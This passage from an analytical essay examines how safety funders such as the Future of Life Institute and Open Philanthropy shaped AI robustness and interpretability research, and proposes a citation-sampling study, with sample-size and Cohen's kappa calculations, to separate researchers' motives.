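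Almost 300 teams applied, so by 2015 there was more interest in the subject than money to pay for it. Some of the 260 or so unsuccessful teams must have continued without the institute's help. Others may have written a proposal only because Musk's money was available.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board (Open Philanthropy, *OpenAI General Support*, 2017). The grant was about three times the total of Open Philanthropy's later robustness and interpretability grants. But it was general support for OpenAI, and Good Ventures noted at the time that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art in AI.

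Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI cannot be divided among the three fields. Christiano and his colleagues released their preference paper three months after the grant, so the grant is unlikely to have started that project. It may have helped to pay for the slower work on language models in 2018 and 2019. OpenAI had other wealthy donors who might have provided the money instead, and Open Philanthropy expected its partnership with the laboratory to matter more than the money.

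Open Philanthropy also began funding doctoral students through its AI Fellowship in 2018. A fellowship can change a career for less money than a grant to a professor, because students are still choosing their subjects. But the programme favoured students who had already shown an interest. Aditi Raghunathan, one of the first fellows, had published on robustness before her fellowship.

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme partly funded by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It is the clearest case of a safety funder persuading a public agency to fund the same research. The agency might otherwise have spent its share on other AI research, including robustness, so the gain for the three fields may be less than $20 million. The programme also started long after robustness and interpretability had begun to grow quickly.

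These sums are tiny compared with total spending on AI. The US government estimated that it spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The Future of Life Institute's grants were about $2.3 million a year, or 0.2% of that. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated that large technology companies spent $20 billion to $30 billion on AI in 2016. The $10 million a year that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI was at most 0.05% of that.

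But most of the government's $1.1 billion had nothing to do with the three fields. If they had received money in proportion to Toner and Acharya's 0.8% share of papers, they would have got about $9 million. The institute's grants equalled about a quarter of that, though not all of the grant money went to the three fields. The government probably spent less than $9 million on them in 2015, since most of the papers came later, and this would make the institute's share larger. Safety money could therefore have made the most difference around 2015, when the fields were small, but the safety funders were then spending much of it on other subjects. By the time they made most of their grants for robustness and interpretability, the fields had grown so much that the same amount of money was a smaller share of the total.

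### A study that could separate the motives

Paper counts and grant totals don't show why someone wrote a given paper. A better study would take one random sample of the papers that cite the 2017 preference paper and another of those that cite the first article in the Circuits thread, then record four things about each sampled paper.

| Recorded for each paper | Possible answers | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
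| Stated motive | Catastrophe, ordinary harm, better products, curiosity | Authors may leave out catastrophe to reach more readers, or mention it to please a funder |
| Funder | Safety charity, government, company, none named | Company salaries rarely appear in acknowledgements |
| Authors' earlier work | Had or had not published on the subject before | Earlier work may have used a different name |
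| Use of the citation | Builds on the method, or only mentions it | Shared code may not be cited |

With 400 papers from each list, a measured share would usually be within 5 percentage points of the true share, since 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) is 0.049. To follow changes over time, the researchers would need at least 100 papers a year, which would give a margin of about 10 points.

Suppose that 80 of the 400 papers mention catastrophe, and that newcomers to the subject wrote 50 of those 80. These 50 papers, or 12.5% of the sample, are the best candidates for work that safety motivation produced. If newcomers also wrote about 60% of the other 320 papers, general excitement about language models would be a likelier explanation for why they arrived than fear of catastrophe. If they wrote only 20%, safety motivation would look much more important.

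The hard part is judging motive consistently. Two people should read every paper, and the study should report how often they agree beyond what chance would produce. Cohen's kappa is the usual measure:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Roytburg and Miller checked their selection of papers in this way and reported a kappa of 0.925 from 111 agreements in 120 cases. But 111/120 is 0.925, so they appear to have reported the plain agreement rate. If each reader accepted about half of the papers, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.85. That is still high, but motive is harder to judge than topic. The LessWrong post reports that language models were poor at scoring a paper's relevance to existential risk, and notes that human judgements can also contradict each other.

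Parts of this study already exist. The LessWrong authors published their code and classification of every paper, so someone could add the authors' earlier work with little extra work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh assessed each paper's motive but used it to decide which papers to include, so their final sample cannot show how common each motive was.

A sample of citing papers would still not show what the authors would have done without safety money. The Future of Life Institute's competition could help answer that question. Expert reviewers chose 37 of almost 300 proposals, and the teams that narrowly missed were probably much like those that narrowly won. If the institute shared its records, researchers could compare how many people in each group were still working on the three fields five or ten years later. With 37 teams on each side, a difference between the groups would have to be about 23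 percentage points to be unlikely to be due to chance, so the comparison could detect only a large effect.
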